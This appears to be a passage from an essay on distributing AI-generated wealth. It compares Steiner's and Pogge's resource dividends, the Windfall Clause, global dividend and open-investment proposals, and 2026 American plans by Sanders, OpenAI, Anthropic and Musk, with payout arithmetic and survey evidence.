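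This charge would mostly not apply to an AI model, because people made it. The fund could charge for the land under a data centre and the copper in its cables, but those are a small part of the system's value. Steiner's view of inheritance goes further. He denies that the dead have a right to decide who gets their property, so what they leave returns to the common pool. When the founder of an AI company died, her shares would be divided equally among everyone, but that might come forty years too late to help a translator who had lost his job.

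Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend, also from the 1990s, would leave governments in control of the resources in their territory but make them pay a small part of the value of any they use or sell. Pogge suggested raising about 1 per cent of world income, then roughly $300 billion a year. He calculated that $2 on each barrel of oil would raise a little under a fifth of that. The money would go towards the basic needs of the poorest people. It would be paid through their governments, but would bypass any that didn't spend it well.

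One per cent of world output is now about $1.2 trillion. Steiner would divide it equally, giving each of 8.2 billion people about $146. Dividing it among the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty would give them about $1,700 each, and someone who gives priority to the worse off will prefer this. The appeal of Steiner's shares is that they belong to people whether or not anyone considers them needy, so a family in Burundi that bought a cow would keep its share.

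### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI researchers O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed a contract in which a company promises, before knowing whether it will earn extremely large profits, to donate a rising share of them. A longer report followed in 2020. The rates work like income tax bands, but the bands are set by the company's profits as a share of world output. In their worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

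| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0.27 trillion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.41 trillion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The total is about $488 billion a year. If the world then has ten billion people, that is $49 for each of them.

Signing the clause early was supposed to be cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that, in 2019, had a 1 per cent chance of ever earning such profits. Discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost of the promise at about $649 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. This comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the $649 million is a one-off cost and the donor's gift was for a single year. The low expected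 cost also makes the promise easier to defend in American courts, which judge directors by what they could reasonably expect when they made a decision, even if the firm later has to pay far more.

But this argument works only while a windfall looks unlikely. Investors who already value an AI company at more than a trillion dollars would see the promise as a serious cost. The thresholds are also high. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit and reach the 20 per cent band only at $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. A company with annual profits of $300 billion would owe $1.8 billion, or 22 cents for each person in the world.

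Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, criticises the Windfall Clause because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues had also worried about evasion, but thought careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some of it. In response to the objection that governments should simply tax the money, they accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that a contract needs only one willing company and can send money abroad, which most taxes don't do.

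O'Keefe and colleagues specify in detail who would pay, but not who would receive the money. They want whoever distributes it to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the developers who sign. A clause that funded only retraining in California could technically meet these criteria.

### A dividend for every person

Yelizarova herself proposes giving each person in the world a lasting legal claim to part of the wealth that AI creates. Her main justification is that AI draws on shared knowledge. A global fund would make regular payments on these claims, starting with the poorest communities and extending to others as it grew. She proposes this for a scenario in which machines do much of the world's work and a few companies and countries keep the proceeds, and she doesn't claim that it would suit every other scenario.

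She considers three sources of money, and finds a weakness in each:

- The fund could take equity in AI companies. Shares are harder to hide than profits, but someone has to acquire them early and guess which firms will win.
- Companies that replace much of their workforce could pay into the fund as a condition of using advanced AI. This needs AI developers to enforce the rule together, when any one of them could win customers by dropping it.
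- Governments could tax AI profits or capital income and pass on some of the revenue. They would have to coordinate, and they have voters at home who want the same money.

Yelizarova also suggests that the public could trade broad copyright exemptions, which AI companies want, for income. This would be only roughly fair, because a novelist whose books trained the model would give up her rights while everyone shared the income.

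Giving people ownership doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. In the 1990s, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few men ended up with the companies. Yelizarova contrasts Russia with Czechoslovakia, which ran large campaigns to explain its vouchers and had a more stable economy. The Czech case is less encouraging than she suggests, because managers of the funds that collected people's vouchers later stripped assets from many of the companies. A global fund could keep people from selling their shares too early by banning sales for some years and paying out only the income. To prevent asset stripping, it would also need honest managers, which public education can't provide.

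### Open Global Investment and people with nothing to invest

Bostrom's alternative, Open Global Investment, would let people anywhere in the world buy shares in the private companies that develop AGI. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the technology but promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the leading project will have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

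Bostrom argues that open investment would spread the gains more widely than an American state project. Even if every American had an equal stake in such a project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96, because Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people. World share ownership is also very unequal, but Bostrom estimates its coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal.

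Those figures don't show who gains from the difference. A cleaner in Ohio with no savings would own as much of the state project as any other American, but none of the private company. A dentist in Munich would own none of the state project, but could buy as much of the private company as he could afford. A farm worker in Burundi would own nothing of either. Open investment looks better on Bostrom's measure largely because people outside America who have savings can invest.

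Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people with nothing to invest. Norway's government could afford to do this for Norwegians, but they are among the people who need it least. Buying $100 of shares for each person in the poorer half of the world would cost about $410 billion, roughly twice what rich countries spend on aid in a year.

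Governments could also tax the companies and their shareholders, and spend the revenue on everyone. But Bostrom wants the host government to reassure investors by promising not to impose confiscatory taxes. Ordinary taxes would continue, but if wages collapsed and the government needed to take much more, investors would say it had broken its promise.

Bostrom returns to the idea that in a rich enough world, a little generosity would be enough to support everyone. Someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give away 0.1 per cent of them and provide every living person with ten solar systems. Bostrom doubts that people will find this reassuring, because such wealth may never arrive and generous owners may change their minds.

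Open investment may help keep the peace, as he argues, but it distributes the gains in proportion to what people already have. If the shares rise tenfold, an investor with $100,000 in shares gains $900,000, one with $100 gains $900, and the farm worker in Burundi gains nothing. When the company first sells shares to the public, it could change this by setting some aside for people who can't pay.

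### The American plans of 2026

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would do nearly the opposite of what Bostrom recommends. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The president would choose seven commissioners from lists provided by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors.

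Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This assumes the fund pays out 5 per cent of its value, or $350 billion, each year. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the money would have to come from company dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends to all their shareholders. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms don't yet make a profit.

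Sanders also told AP that the public would lose nothing if the AI bubble burst (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). Taxpayers would have put no money in, but a family that had come to rely on the $1,000 would be worse off when it stopped.

The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. But others also support the idea of a public stake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using AI shares to fund investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake.

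The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received 26 per cent of the company's equity in a 2025 restructuring, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). At the end of that year, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, and it had given away about $41 million during the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It has also committed $25 billion in the longer run, without setting a date.

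Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The company said it might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*), but it hadn't said which populations. The plan needed stockholders' approval and had no timetable for payments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

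Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. Hours later he pledged to give "every kid in America" one of his own SpaceX shares in 2027. SpaceX now includes his AI company, xAI. The Straits Times' *Musk says he will gift SpaceX shares to ‘every kid in America’* (2026) calculates that the gift would be worth around $10.5 billion, based on about 72 million children and a share price of $146, but notes that Musk has often floated ideas that came to nothing. He did not respond publicly when people asked whether non-citizen children living in the country would qualify, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America*.

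| Plan | Who is eligible | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | "The American people", in whatever manner Congress decides | Cash and public services |
| OpenAI Foundation | Recipients of its grants; no individual has an entitlement | Grants for health research, AI safety, jobs and communities |
| Anthropic's fund | Not announced | Possibly donations or direct payments |
| Musk's pledge | Children in America, perhaps only citizens | One share each |

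Musk's pledge is the only one of the four proposals that would clearly make individuals owners. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would own the shares, and Congress could reduce the payments in a bad year, as Alaska's legislature does.

### Payments that stop at the border

Within the United States, Sanders's plan would come close to what an ethical individualist wants. If Congress paid everyone the same amount, a cleaner in Ohio would count for exactly as much as a banker in New York. Nobody would have to infer from a rise in average income that the cleaner had received something, because she would have the money. (It might still miss people without bank accounts or settled addresses.)

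The same plan fails people outside the country. A hedge fund manager in Connecticut who did nothing to train an American model gets $1,000 a year, while a woman in Nairobi who labelled images for it gets nothing. An individualist would ask what justifies treating them differently, and neither need nor contribution can.

The bill's operative clauses provide for payments to Americans, but its findings don't support that limit either. They attribute the value of AI to "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth must benefit humanity. If humanity supplied the knowledge and everyone has an equal claim to the return, Americans are due about 4 per cent of the money. They may have supplied more than 4 per cent of the text and research, but surely not all of it.

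A statist has a better defence of the bill. On Blake's view, for example, the American government owes equal shares to the people it taxes and polices, so it may spend American tax revenue on them first. This defence is consistent, but it rests on the government's power over its citizens, not on the knowledge of humanity. It also assumes that other governments can do the same for their own people. Malawi's government could pass the same bill and collect nothing, because Malawi has no large AI companies to tax.

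Company plans differ from government plans because a company has no citizens. A foundation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity can't easily justify favoring Americans by pointing to a shared government. Grants for medical research needn't favor them, because a treatment for Alzheimer's disease could eventually help people anywhere, though it would help a woman in Nairobi only if her clinic could afford it.

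### How large the profits would have to be

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026. Five per cent of that is $87.5 billion. The table divides this sum, and the amounts in the other American plans, by about 343 million US residents and by the 8.2 billion people in the world.

| Source of money | Total | Per US resident | Per person worldwide |
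|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, yearly payout | $350 billion | $1,020 | $43 |
| OpenAI Foundation's whole holding | $167 billion | $487 | $20 |
| Anthropic's initial 5% | $87.5 billion | $255 | $11 |
| Musk's pledge | $10.5 billion | $31 | $1.28 |

Only the first row is an annual sum. If Anthropic's fund kept its shares and paid out 4 per cent of their value each year, that would be $3.5 billion a year, or about 43 cents a person. Like the seabed money, that is too little to send to everyone, but it could help a few million very poor people.

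To pay everyone in the world $100 a year from a 4 per cent payout, a fund would need about $20 trillion, nearly twelve times Anthropic's entire first-day value. It could instead receive a share of AI profits each year. If it gets a fraction *t* of those profits and spends a fraction *c* of its money on delivery, then paying *d* dollars to each of *N* people requires total profits of

*N* × *d* ÷ (*t* × (1 − *c*))

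These results assume delivery costs of 10 per cent. The $274 is the yearly total of the $0.75 a day paid by the long-running basic income in Kenya.

| Annual payment | AI profits needed if the fund gets 10% | If it gets 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to everyone | $9.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $1,000 to everyone | $91 trillion | $18 trillion |
| $274 to the poorest 700 million people | $2.1 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

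Paying everyone $1,000 from a tenth of the profits would require total profits of $91 trillion, about three-quarters of the world's present output. Profits could reach that level only if AI had transformed the economy. Paying the same amount to only the poorest 700 million people would require profits that a very successful industry might earn without such a transformation.

For someone living on $600 a year, $100 is two months' income, while a well-paid engineer might not notice it. Starting with the poorest, as Yelizarova suggests, is therefore the only way for a global dividend to change lives before the profits become extraordinary. Steiner might object that this turns a share into a benefit for the needy. The fund could partly meet his objection by recording everyone's claim from the start and paying the poorest first, so that richer people would keep their right to the money while they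 waited for it.

### Registration, capital flight and control

A fund that pays individuals must identify them and avoid paying anyone twice. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. India has registered well over a billion people using fingerprints and iris scans, at about a dollar each, so the task is feasible and inexpensive relative to any payment worth making. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give each person a single digital identity, but regulators in Kenya and Spain, among others, have ordered it to stop collecting scans over privacy concerns.

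A fund can tolerate some fraud. Suppose it divides $10,000 equally among 100 people. If five of them register twice, there are 105 claims, and each is worth about $95 instead of $100. If strict checks prevent this but wrongly reject five people, the other 95 get about $105 each and those five get nothing. The people who fail such checks are often old or very poor, with worn fingerprints or no papers. An individualist should usually accept a few double payments to avoid excluding them.

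Capital flight is a problem for any country that acts alone. If the United States took half of every large AI company, founders might start the next one in Singapore, and investors might worry that Congress would take more later. Sanders's bill contains rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, according to Roll Call, but those can't stop someone from founding a new company abroad. A government could instead tax companies on their sales to its residents, wherever the companies are headquartered. A company could then avoid the tax only by giving up its customers in that country. This works well for a market as large as America's but badly for one as small as Malawi's.

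Countries could also agree on a common minimum rate, which would leave companies with less to gain by moving. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed to a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent. But the United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its multinationals, which include most of the leading AI companies.

If a hostile government blocks payments, the fund could hold people's shares in trust, with interest. Someone due $100 a year who couldn't collect it for ten years would have about $1,200 at 4 per cent interest. They could claim it after fleeing the country or after the government fell. The fund would need a rule for people who died waiting, presumably that their children inherit.

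The hardest objection is that people who depend on a payment have reason to fear whoever controls the fund and can stop the payment, whether that is a company or a president. Anthropic will wholly own its Public Benefit Fund. An independent trust will elect most of Anthropic's board, and the company's co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The people the fund is meant to help have no vote. The founders may well be generous, but those people cannot enforce a promise of 2 per cent more "at the board's discretion".

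The OpenAI Foundation also has a conflict of interest, because it controls the company whose shares make up its wealth. If its directors delayed a profitable product because it was dangerous, they would also reduce the foundation's budget for grants. Recipients whose income rises with AI profits could face the same conflict, because they would have a reason to want fewer limits on AI companies, including limits that would protect other people's jobs.

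A fund could reduce these dangers by holding shares in many companies, so that its payments didn't depend on one company's success. It could pay according to a published formula and give recipients the right to sue if it didn't, much as tribal law secures the payments of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Recipients could also elect some of the trustees. None of this would help much if the government where the fund kept its assets seized them, which is a reason to spread the assets across several countries.

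### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing AI wealth. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 57 per cent chose free public services for their own community if AI automated many jobs, while only 10 per cent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent wanted cash sent straight to people and 9 per cent wanted government grants or better public services.

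The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. This fits the other answers, since 56 per cent distrusted their government and nearly half named corruption as a worry about any such fund. A simpler explanation may be that people think a distant global fund would be good at sending money but bad at running a clinic, whatever they think of their own government.

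Respondents also favoured need over equal division. When money was short, 55 per cent preferred to give more to fewer people in real need, and 64 per cent would start in the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused the poverty there. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46 per cent said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 per cent wanted compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent thought companies owed people for using their data. 69 per cent wanted a large representative council in charge of a fund that had reached global scale. More of them would choose the council's members for expertise than by election, and only 11 per cent would let governments appoint them.

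The organisers make clear that the sample isn't representative of the world. They recruited people through an online research platform, and two-thirds were under 35. People who already earn money online may find it easier than most to imagine a global fund paying them. People without phones, who have the most to gain from a fund that starts with the poorest, could not have taken part.

Much larger surveys suggest that support for paying people across borders extends well beyond this group. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries and found majority support for a global tax on the very rich that would help finance poor countries. Their further surveys described a plan to charge for carbon emissions worldwide and use the revenue to pay every adult about $30 a month. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over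 half of Americans supported it, even after learning that it would leave the typical person in their own country worse off. These questions were about climate and wealth, so they don't show that people would accept the same for AI profits. It is also much easier to support a tax in a survey than to pay it. Still, politicians who assume that voters would never share money with foreigners probably overestimate the evidence for that view.
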